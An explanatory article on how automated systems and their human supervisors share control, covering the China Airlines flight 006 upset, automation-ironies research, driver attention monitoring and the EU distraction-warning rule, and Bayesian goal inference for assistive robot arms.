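# Human-machine joint control: how machines communicate their state and intentions to the people who share responsibility with them

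## Shared control and how people lose track of it

In joint control, a person and a machine both help control one task, at the same time or in turns. Examples include a driver and a lane-keeping system, a pilot and an autopilot, a surgeon and a powered instrument, and an office worker and an AI agent (a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools). Engineers and psychologists have studied such pairings since automatic control spread through factories and cockpits. Much of their work concerns a recurring failure in which a machine compensates for a growing problem until it reaches its limits, and the person who then takes over does not know what the machine had been compensating for.

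A 1985 airliner accident shows this failure almost second by second, because the aircraft landed safely afterwards with its flight recorder still working.

### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles lost power in its outer right engine. The plane was nearly ten hours into the flight, at 41,000 feet and about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened next.

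Two automatic systems were flying the aircraft. A Performance Management System set the thrust and held the altitude. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its track by moving the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. It did not move the rudder, the tail surface that swings the nose left or right. When an outer engine fails, a 747 yaws and rolls toward the dead engine, and the efficient way to correct this is mostly with the rudder. This autopilot could only turn the control wheel the other way, by at most about 22 degrees.

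The engine failed in two stages. Shortly after 10:11, the throttles moved forward to recover speed lost in turbulence, but the outer right engine did not accelerate with the other three. For about a minute and a half, the autopilot compensated easily with the wheel a few degrees to the left. At about 10:12:42, the engine flamed out. According to the recorder, the wheel then moved a long way before the aircraft's bank changed at all.

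| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For most of this time the crew could see little sign of trouble. The attitude indicator, which displays pitch and bank against an artificial horizon, showed level wings or a very slight left bank. The heading drifted by about four degrees in three minutes. The captain concentrated on the falling airspeed, which was obvious and alarming. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed the situation getting worse, by turning further and further to the left. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and he did not regularly scan it.

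In its training manual, Boeing told pilots in this situation to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disengage the autopilot. The captain left the autopilot on and used no rudder. At about 10:14:30, with the aircraft already banked some 20 degrees to the right, he switched off the Performance Management System so he could lower the nose with a knob on the autopilot. The speed kept dropping, and twenty seconds later he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down by hand.

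By then the autopilot had been at its limit for 67 seconds and the aircraft had already rolled 64 degrees. Disconnecting the autopilot removed the remaining correction and gave control to the captain, who thought his problem was speed. The control wheel returned to centre within about four seconds and then went as far as 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The aircraft entered cloud, rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. Both pilots saw the horizon lines on their attitude indicators spin and concluded that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer concluded that the other three engines had failed too. According to the NTSB, both conclusions were wrong. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft left the cloud and he could see the real horizon. The recovery tore away parts of the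 tail, and two people were seriously injured.

The Board named the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem, and his failure to monitor his instruments, as the probable cause, with his over-reliance on the autopilot contributing. It also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". These findings point to different remedies, a better pilot for the first and a more communicative autopilot for the second. The criticism of the captain is fair. He had more than three minutes, and crews on two earlier flights that week had met much the same fault in the same engine and carried on to their destinations. The Board also considered fatigue (it was after two in the morning in Taipei) and did not find that it had impaired him. But it is very hard to monitor a system whose difficulty stays hidden until 15 seconds before the aircraft starts to bank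 the wrong way.

### Forms of control, and what a machine can show

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the task at the same time, as when a driver and a car both turn the steering wheel. In traded control, they take turns. In supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches, and steps in when needed, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Real systems move between these forms, sometimes within a minute. Almost all of Flight 006 was under supervisory control, and the NTSB wrote that the crew had been "relegated to the role of monitors". In the twenty seconds before the autopilot was disconnected, the captain was commanding the pitch through the autopilot's knob while the autopilot alone handled the roll, which is close to shared control. Disconnecting the autopilot was a trade of control from the machine to the crew.

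In a handover, a person or a machine passes control to the other, along with the information needed to continue. On flight 006, control passed without that information.

That information comes in several kinds, and a display can supply one while omitting the others. A machine's state is what it is doing now and how much room it has left: here, holding the wheel 22.9 degrees to the left with nothing in reserve. Its intention, in the modest sense that engineers give the word, is what it will do next under its present settings: keep following the programmed track. Its reasons are the facts and rules that produce the action: an engine on the right is dead, and this autopilot has no rudder to correct with. The crew had selected the settings, so they knew the intention. The state was visible to anyone who looked at the wheel. Nothing in the cockpit connected the wheel to the engine, and a pilot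 had to work out that reason from his own knowledge of the autopilot. (State also includes the machine's mode, the setting that determines how it behaves and what a given input does, and confusion about modes has its own history of accidents.)

Engineers often describe the division of labour as a level of automation. The idea goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, whose scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person agrees, or carry it out unless the person objects. The best-known scale today is for cars and is published by SAE International, the automotive engineering society. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it and watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may do other things but must be able to take over when the car issues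 a takeover request, usually with only seconds' notice. The crew of flight 006 had roughly a level 2 job, since the autopilot flew the plane and they were responsible for noticing when it could not.

Levels are a convenient shorthand, but researchers have criticized them for years. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a paper by David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, that collects some of the criticisms, including that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber also argues that level 3 should involve the person more than the SAE definition does, in navigation and in monitoring both the surroundings and the system. Flight 006 shows another gap. A level describes who does what when everything is working normally, but not how close the machine is to its limits.

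### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who has long studied this problem, divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things that matter. Level 2 is understanding what they mean together, in relation to one's goals. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. A person can fail at any level, and a failure at one level usually undermines the levels above it.

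The captain of flight 006 saw the airspeed falling but did not see that the aircraft was banking until he disconnected the autopilot, although the attitude indicator sits directly beside the airspeed indicator. The NTSB concluded that his scan of the instruments had broken down and that his eyes had fixed on the airspeed.

The captain's understanding was also partial. He knew that the engine was dead, and as an experienced 747 captain he had every reason to know that the autopilot could not use the rudder. But he did not combine these facts with the falling speed and realize that the autopilot was running out of ways to control the aircraft. Later, in the dive, both pilots perceived the attitude indicators correctly but misunderstood them. The indicators showed that the aircraft was rolling, and the pilots thought the instruments were broken. The flight engineer read low thrust on three engines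 and inferred that they had failed, when their throttles were at or near idle.

The crew failed to project what would happen next because they had not understood the current situation. Someone who had understood it at 10:13:43 could have foreseen that the aircraft would roll to the right as it slowed, and that whoever disconnected the autopilot would have to make a large correction immediately. For this sort of reason, Boeing's manual advised pilots to hold the controls firmly when disconnecting the autopilot.

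Endsley uses the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the wider loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor a task that a machine performs. Slides from her company, SA Technologies, divide the problem into two parts, which are difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty then working out what state it is in. They also list conditions that make both worse, including complex systems, poor mental models of how the automation works, and displays that change along with the job. The crew of Flight 006 had both difficulties, since they noticed the roll late and then could not make sense of it.

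### Bainbridge's ironies

Two years before the accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this should be expected. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the rare and difficult ones. The operator is also supposed to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

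Each of these duties depends on abilities that automation weakens. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. An expert operator who has spent months watching may therefore have become a novice by the time the system fails. Such operators tend to over-correct, and then cannot tell whether the dial readings reflect a fault in the plant or their own mistake. Yet they take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

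Knowledge fades in a similar way, because how well people recall something depends on how often they use it. A shorter-lived kind of knowledge, the running sense of what the process is doing and where it is heading, takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. The captain of flight 006 had been back on duty for about two hours, but he had spent them watching an autopilot and had no feel for the forces on the wheel.

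Monitoring an automatic controller is harder than it looks. Studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. The plant's owners also ask the operator to check that the controller is doing the job properly, even though they installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

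Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is past controlling. This closely matches what happened on flight 006. She concluded that the automatic system should itself watch for unusual movements in the variables it controls, and that it should fail obviously. Gradual decline is a virtue in a human worker, but it conceals the failure in a machine that someone else has to monitor.

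Her remedy for lost skill is a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or time in a simulator, though she acknowledged that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. In the accident report, for example, the captain had 15,494 flying hours and had never had an engine fail in flight. He had practised engine failures in the simulator many times, but his airline's simulator course did not cover recovery from unusual attitudes, the skill he needed in the cloud. The NTSB found the major US carriers' courses much the same.

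Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies, and some of them give reasons not to always prefer manual control. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do, performance was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft itself reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think. The captain of flight 006 kept his autopilot on for more or less the same reason. Switching it off would have given him the feel of the aircraft but taken some of his attention away from the engine. He needed the autopilot's help and some indication of what he was missing while it was on.

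*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields in which technology is critical, found that Bainbridge's ironies persisted even though machines had become faster and more reliable since she wrote about them.

### Testing the effect of control

If watching a machine makes people slower to recover when it fails, people who keep some of the decisions should recover faster. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. The experimenters varied how much of the deciding participants kept. When the expert system failed and participants had to continue without it, the experimenters measured how long they took to decide and how much they understood of the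 situation.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The experiment was also meant to help separate several suspected causes of this loss: people might grow complacent and stop watching, the automation might change the feedback they get, or they might shift from actively working something out to passively receiving it. Endsley and Kiris judged the shift to passive processing the most likely cause.

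This is good evidence that people can follow a task less well simply because they are no longer doing it themselves. It applies only partly to flight 006, because a pilot in a rolling aircraft has almost no time to think, unlike someone choosing a route. The lost feedback may also have mattered more in the air, since a navigation task involves no control forces to feel. The NTSB thought that the captain would probably have noticed the growing force on the wheel if his hands had been on it.

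A later experiment suggests that more human involvement isn't always better. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a control task into functions, such as monitoring, generating options, choosing among them and carrying out the choice, and assigned these to the person and the computer in different combinations. Thirty people worked through the resulting levels of automation in a simulation with occasional automation failures. Automating the carrying-out helped most while everything worked, but it hurt recovery when the automation failed. A designer who tests a system only in normal operation will therefore miss the harm to recovery.

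### Complacency and automation bias

In this field, complacency means monitoring a machine less than the situation requires because one assumes it is working. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. It produces errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person makes a mistake by following the machine. Complacency and automation bias can both lead to overreliance, which is accepting a machine's output or action when it is wrong.

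The NTSB's report on flight 006 cites two earlier cases in which aircraft ran off the end of the runway after their crews let an automatic throttle hold a speed well above the correct approach speed they had calculated themselves. The captain of flight 006 also relied on automation, assuming that the autopilot was keeping the wings level, but he was working hard on the wrong problem. "Complacency" suggests a slack attitude, yet much of what people call complacency is a busy person taking attention away from something that has never failed before. That is a reasonable way to divide attention when a machine has worked correctly for ten hours, which is why telling operators to be more vigilant accomplishes so little.

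### The research problem

Nearly thirty years after the accident, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz cited flight 006 in *Reflections and Framing* (2014), a memo that set out topics for Stanford University's long-running One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In a paragraph on people and machines working together, Horvitz asks how control might pass efficiently between the two in cars, planes and surgical tools, and how "mixed-control" systems might draw on guidance from both. He also calls for machines that can explain their reasoning, so that people can follow the steps as well as the conclusion. He describes flight 006 as a troubling case of the "baton of control" changing hands, and notes that it happened with a traditional control system. He does not propose a method for managing such handovers.

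The flight suggests what a method would have to include. The machine would have to detect what the pilot was paying attention to, and in principle a camera could have detected that the captain was looking at the airspeed indicator. It would have to decide whether to interrupt him. About a minute passed between the flameout and the moment the wheel reached its limit, and during that minute the aircraft was still easy to save. The machine would have to show that it had almost no correction left and that a roll to the right would follow. It would also have to explain why, in terms the pilot could act on. "Right engine out, no rudder applied" tells a pilot who is thinking about speed to use the rudder pedals, whereas "autopilot at limit" means little to him. Then it would have to hand over control, ideally while the wings were still level and the captain's hands were already on the wheel.

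## Estimating whether a person is paying attention

Software that checked only whether the captain of flight 006 was watching his instrument panel would have classed him as attentive. Car makers face the same difficulty with driver monitoring, the automatic estimation of whether a driver is alert and attending to the road. Cameras can measure fairly well where a driver's eyes point, but it is much harder to measure whether the driver has understood what is there and will respond to it.

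### From an infrared image to a warning

A typical monitor has a small infrared camera on or near the steering column, with infrared lamps beside it. The driver cannot see the light, so the system works at night without dazzling anyone, and many sunglasses let the light through. Software finds the face in the image many times a second and locates fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It estimates the head pose, the direction the head faces, from the arrangement of those points. It then estimates the gaze from the position of the pupil, often relative to the lamps' small reflection on the eye.

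The software combines head pose and gaze to calculate a line from the driver's eyes into the cabin. It compares that line with a map of the car's interior and assigns the glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the centre screen or the driver's lap. If it cannot find the pupils, it uses head pose alone, which is less precise and gives wrong results for drivers who move their eyes but keep their heads still.

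Gaps in eye-tracking data are common enough to affect a system's design. In a 2018 experiment, *Adaptive automation*, the eye tracker sometimes lost the driver's eyes, and it had more trouble with some drivers than with others. The researchers only needed to know whether the driver was looking at a monitor, and they filtered this reading over 1.5 or 4.5 seconds to bridge short gaps such as blinks. A longer filter removes more false readings but also delays every later step that depends on the result.

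The next stage turns the stream of zones into an attention estimate. The simplest method times the current glance away from the road. A buffer also accounts for earlier glances. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the car warns the driver, usually with a message or icon first, then with a sound or vibration. Some cars also slow down or switch the assistance off.

Drowsiness needs a separate measure, because a sleepy driver may face the road the whole time. The usual one is PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are nearly closed. Researchers commonly count the eyes as nearly closed when the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil, and they average over a minute or so. If a driver's eyes are nearly closed for 9 seconds out of 60, PERCLOS is 15%. Averaging makes the measure steady but slow to respond. A single three-second closure adds only five percentage points to a one-minute PERCLOS, yet a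 car at 100 km/h travels more than 80 metres in that time. A monitor therefore also needs a timer for long closures.

Many cars that steer themselves within a lane instead estimate attention from the steering wheel. A sensor measures torque, the twisting force on the wheel, and the software treats a small force as a sign that the driver is holding it. This is a weaker signal than gaze. A driver can hold the wheel lightly on a straight road without producing measurable torque, and a weight tied to the rim can produce torque on its own. Even a correct reading doesn't establish attention, because a driver with one hand on the wheel may be reading a phone held in the other.

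The torque check can also interfere with control. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and prompted the driver to take over. Another found it hard to get Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to detect hands on the wheel without accidentally switching it off.

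### A glance sequence through the AttenD buffer

A timer that restarts with every glance misses the common habit of reading a message in several short looks, with a glance at the road between them. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, designed the AttenD algorithm to detect this. AttenD keeps a running balance, measured in seconds, that starts at its maximum of 2.0. The balance falls by one second per second while the driver looks away from the road. When the driver looks back, it holds steady for 0.1 seconds and then rises at the same rate. Because drivers need their mirrors and speedometer, the balance doesn't fall during the first second of a glance at one of these. When the balance reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

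Suppose a driver checks a mirror, looks at the road, and then tries to find a song on the centre screen.

| Time | Where the driver looks | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | mirror | 2.0 (no cost in the first second) |
| 1–2 s | road | 2.0 (already full) |
| 2–3 s | screen | 1.0 |
| 3–4 s | screen until 3.5 s, then road | falls to 0.5, waits 0.1 s, rises to 0.9 |
| 4–5 s | screen | 0 at 4.9 s: distracted |

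The driver's buffer reaches zero at 4.9 seconds, although no look at the screen lasted longer than 1.5 seconds. If the driver had kept looking at the road from 3.5 seconds on, the buffer would have been full again 1.6 seconds later.

These numbers are design choices, and a driver's understanding of the traffic does not really recover at the buffer's rate of one second per second. At a busy junction, two seconds of looking may be far too little to restore it. A full buffer shows only that the driver's eyes were on the road recently.

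### Inferring attention from several clues

A buffer produces a definite answer even when the evidence is poor. The alternative is to compute the probability of each state of attention from all the clues. In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) described systems of this kind that their team at Microsoft Research had built to decide when a computer in an office should pass on a message.

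Their Notification Platform read the person's appointments from a calendar, logged activity on the computer, analysed the sound in the room, and used a camera to estimate head pose. Software reduced these data to short findings, such as "voice trace detected", "single application focus", or the person looking away from the display. Every few seconds, a Bayesian network (a model of how likely each finding is under each possible state) used the latest findings to update the probability of each state. One version distinguished about 15 states. In an example from the paper, "high-focus solo activity" is the most likely state, while low-focus solo activity and a conversation in the office had recently been competing possibilities.

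Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person is either working alone (probability 0.6) or talking to a visitor (0.4). The microphone picks up a voice, which happens 10% of the time when the person is working alone, because of the radio, and 80% of the time when there is a visitor. Multiplying gives 0.06 for working alone and 0.32 for a visitor, so the probability of a conversation rises to 84%. Then the keyboard registers steady typing, which happens 80% of the time when the person is working alone and 10% of the time during a conversation. If the two clues are independent once the state is known, the products become 0.048 and 0.032, and working alone is again more likely, at 60%. The voice was probably the radio, but there is still a 40% chance of a visitor.

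The models also carried probabilities forward in time, since a person who was deep in work ten seconds ago probably still is. The platform used the result to weigh the disruption of interrupting against the value of the message. A related system, Quartet, let a speaker change slides by voice and had to determine whether each remark was meant for the computer or the audience. It used both the wording and the speaker's pose, and could distinguish remarks about the system from remarks addressed to it.

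In a car, this approach would treat a missing eye signal as one weak clue and combine it with steering, speed and the last few minutes of behaviour. It requires more work from the designer, who has to supply or learn all those probabilities. Horvitz and colleagues reported that an earlier system classified the urgency of email very well, but they gave no comparable figure for how often the inferred state of attention was right. Even a carefully computed probability of attention depends on how the designer defines attention.

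### Crashes with eyes on the road

Driver monitoring is usually based on the assumption that a driver who sees a hazard will respond to it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten et al., 2018) tested this on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag.

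The first 30 drivers received brief instructions and no attention reminders, and their car braked for the object by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road at least once for more than eight seconds. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76, the car neither braked nor warned. It did remind them to watch the road, for example after a single glance away of 3.4 seconds. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by hand, following a fixed algorithm, so eye-tracker errors could not have affected the results. Sixteen of the 76 had read a two-page manual about the system's limits. The other 60 learned from half an hour of training, which included videos, that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and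 were reminded after five seconds with their hands off it.

| Reminders | Preparation | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Manual | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Eyes | Training | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Eyes | Training | Dummy car | 15 | 3 |
| Eyes and hands | Training | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Eyes and hands | Training | Dummy car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. The reminders made drivers watch the road far more steadily than the first group did. Of the nine who crashed under the hands-on-wheel rule, seven had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision. Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, or had realized too late that it would not.

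In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used recordings of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response. The object was visible for a few seconds, starting about 11 seconds before the car reached it, and the lead car then hid it until about three seconds before. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Drivers who reported high trust in the car and those who reported low trust both showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. All 21 crashes were among the 46 high-trust drivers. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer sooner.

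So looking at a hazard does not prove that a driver will avoid it, but gaze is still relevant. In the sixty-driver experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about 7% of those who did not crash. The trust ratings may be biased because drivers gave them after the event, and a driver who has just hit a dummy car has an obvious reason to say that they trusted the automation. The hands-on-wheel comparison had only 30 drivers on each side, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The 28% figure is poor evidence of how often drivers would crash on a public road, because the participants knew they were in a test with researchers on board, and some said that hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous.

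*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 driving-simulator experiment, provides similar evidence with different hazards. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and came closer to a collision, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. There was only one significant difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, described in the paper as a possible false positive. The delay therefore seems to have come mainly after drivers had looked at the hazard.

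### How drivers adapt to reminders

Reminders can also teach people to respond to them without paying more attention. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, followed a small group of Tesla drivers for several weeks. The drivers soon learned to answer the car's prompts to put their hands on the wheel, so fewer warnings escalated. Over the same weeks, they looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the prompts. If the car had used quick responses to measure attention, it would have wrongly recorded an improvement.

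This is partly a fault of the torque signal, because nudging the wheel takes the driver no effort. Reminders tied to gaze are harder to satisfy without looking up. They kept drivers' eyes on the road in the Volvo experiments, but only during one half-hour drive, not over several weeks of ordinary use. The Volvo drivers who crashed needed to know that the car would not brake for the object ahead, and reminders to watch the road would not have given them that information.

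### A wandering mind

Drivers can also look at the road while thinking about something else. Cameras may pick up indirect signs of this, since people who are deep in thought tend to fix their gaze on the centre of the road and check mirrors less. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the 30 minutes before the object appeared, which linked a higher risk of crashing to paying little attention to the road (as 70% of the drivers who crashed did), responding slowly to reminders, and spending an unusually high share of time looking at the road centre. AttenD would give a driver with the last pattern a perfect score.

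Turning such signs into a warning is difficult. Researchers cannot observe thoughts directly, so they usually interrupt people to ask what they were thinking about, then train a detector on the answers. The interruptions change the task, and people may not know how long their minds had been elsewhere. Attentive drivers also far outnumber inattentive ones, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers' minds wander 20% of the time, and that a detector catches 80% of those moments but misclassifies 20% of the attentive ones. Out of 100 moments, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones. Half of its warnings would go to drivers who were already concentrating on the road and had nothing to correct.

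### What the EU rule requires

Since 7 July 2026, the EU has required all new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have an advanced driver distraction warning system. Newly approved types have needed one since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 13.7.2023* (2023), number 2023/2590 in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covers only long visual distraction, so the systems do not yet have to detect a wandering mind. The Commission's stated reasons are that the technology is immature and that drivers and seating positions vary. It plans further requirements by July 2027, including some on intermittent and cognitive distraction.

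The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the technical rules. The system must turn on automatically above 20 km/h and work by day and night. It must track whether the driver's gaze falls in a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level, which includes the lap, the knees and much of the centre console. The zone excludes the windows and a margin around them, the roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side, though a manufacturer may add some of these areas.

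If the driver's gaze stays in the zone at 50 km/h or more, the car must warn them within 3.5 seconds, in which time it travels at least 49 metres. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. The car must give a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and the warning may intensify until the driver looks up.

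The rule therefore covers only long downward glances. The song search in the table above would not trigger a warning, and neither would a long look out of a side window or at a phone held up near the windscreen. A driver who repeatedly looked at their lap for three seconds and then at the road for one might never hear a warning. A manufacturer may also switch the system off while the car is steering and controlling its own speed, if the assistance system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. This leaves much of the supervision that the Volvo experiments examined to other requirements.

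To approve a vehicle, testers seat at least one driver in it, by default without glasses, a hat or any facial hair except eyebrows. The driver stares at a series of points, such as each knee, the glove box and the infotainment display, at two speeds. If a warning doesn't come in time, the testers may repeat that point up to twice, and the vehicle fails if both repeats fail. The manufacturer must separately submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a similar regulation, based on the EU's, in March 2026.

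All of these track tests check for missed warnings. The annexes also require manufacturers to minimise false warnings but set no figure for them. IIHS research suggests that this matters, because drivers commonly switched off lane-departure warnings they found annoying or unnecessary. The EU rule also lets drivers switch off distraction warnings, although the system turns back on each time the car starts. A system could therefore pass the track tests even if drivers switch it off at the start of every journey.

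### The privacy dispute

The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's gaze but does not specify the technology. In practice that means a camera, and news reports have described the rule as a camera requirement. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, for instance, writes of rules that point a camera at the driver's face for the whole journey.

The annexes require the system to work without biometric data that identify anyone in the vehicle. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a "closed-loop system", and any processing of personal data must follow EU data protection law. The rule does not require a car to send images or records of distraction to anyone.

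Critics doubt that the limits will hold. In *Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers*, a July 2026 opinion piece for the American magazine Reason, Tuccille argues that once every car has the hardware, a software change and some storage are enough to turn a safety device into a surveillance device. He points to American drivers whose insurance premiums rose because their cars had shared data on how they drove. He also cites a British survey of more than 1,500 drivers, 54% of whom had switched off at least one of five driver-assistance features, and expects in-car cameras to increase resentment.

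The survey covers assistance features in general, so it is weak evidence about attitudes to cameras. The insurance cases are more relevant to the dispute. They happened in the United States, where the EU's limits do not apply, but they show that car makers have had the means and a motive to share data about drivers. The annexes require the technical service, which tests vehicles for approval, to ensure that a system meets every technical criterion, including the data limits. They give a detailed procedure for testing where a driver's gaze triggers a warning, but none for testing what the car stores or transmits, and they do not define "closed loop".

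Switching the system off does not necessarily stop the monitoring. The manufacturer may let drivers deactivate the whole system or only its warnings, and in the second case the camera can keep tracking the driver's eyes. Tuccille suggests covering the camera with electrical tape, but the annexes require a car to show a constant failure warning when its sensor receives no light.

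## Inferring what a person is trying to do

A camera may show that a driver is looking at the next lane, but the driver could be about to move into it or only checking it. To help with the manoeuvre, the car has to estimate which. Robotics researchers have studied this problem closely with remotely controlled robot arms. A joystick controls only a few directions at once, while the arm has to reach, turn its hand and close its fingers, so steering it directly is slow and sometimes impossible. Software that could infer which cup the person wanted to pick up could handle the movements that the joystick cannot. Roboticists often call this form of shared control "shared autonomy".

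The person could also state the goal directly, for example by tapping the cup on a screen. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, accept that this sometimes works, but argue that inferring the goal from movement is often faster and lets people change their minds halfway. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* (2025), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, adds that people often plan a path and follow it in one intuitive process. Announcing the path separately gives them a second task, which can slow them down or cause mistakes. The Karlsruhe researchers propose estimating the path from the person's control inputs instead, though they tested this only in simulation.

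### Goal inference by Bayes' rule

The usual method is the one that Horvitz's team used to estimate attention, applied to goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person has done anything. The second is the probability that someone with that goal would act in this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software multiplies the two factors for each goal on its list, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

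The second factor requires a model of how people behave. The standard choice treats them as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes choose poor ones, and that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action for that goal)

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses good moves. When β is zero, the person moves at random, and when it is very large, they almost always make the best move.

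In a simple example, a robot hand can move one step left, right or forward at a time. A red cup stands three steps ahead and two to the left, and a blue cup three steps ahead and two to the right. A move that adds n steps to the shortest route gets a weight of exp(−βn). At the start, forward and left add no steps on the way to the red cup, while right adds two, the step itself and one to undo it. With β = 1, the weights for forward, left and right are 1, 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. For the blue cup, the probabilities of left and right swap. Before the first move, each cup has a 50% probability of being the goal.

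| Joystick movement | Probability if red | Probability if blue | Red cup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.468 | 0.468 | 50% |
| Left | 0.468 | 0.063 | 88% |
| Left | 0.468 | 0.063 | 98% |

The first movement is equally good for reaching either cup, so it doesn't change the estimate. Each push to the left is about 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants the red cup as from someone who wants the blue one. If the third movement had been to the right, the estimate would have returned to 50%. With a prior of 80% for the blue cup, because the person usually takes it, the first push to the left would raise the probability of the red cup only to 65%.

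The calculation has to leave out the robot's own movements. Otherwise, when the arm moved toward the red cup because that was the likelier goal, the movement would count as further evidence for the red cup. For this reason, the predictor in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses only the person's inputs.

### Blending the two commands

Once the software has an estimate, it must decide how far to act on it. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many earlier methods of assistance are versions of one rule, which they developed further in a journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

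command = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the person's command, P is the command the robot predicts would take the person to their goal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. After the three movements in the example, the hand is directly in line with the red cup and two steps short of it. If the person keeps pushing left at 4 cm per second while the robot plans to go forward at the same speed, then at α = 0.5 the hand moves diagonally, at 2 cm per second left and 2 cm per second forward.

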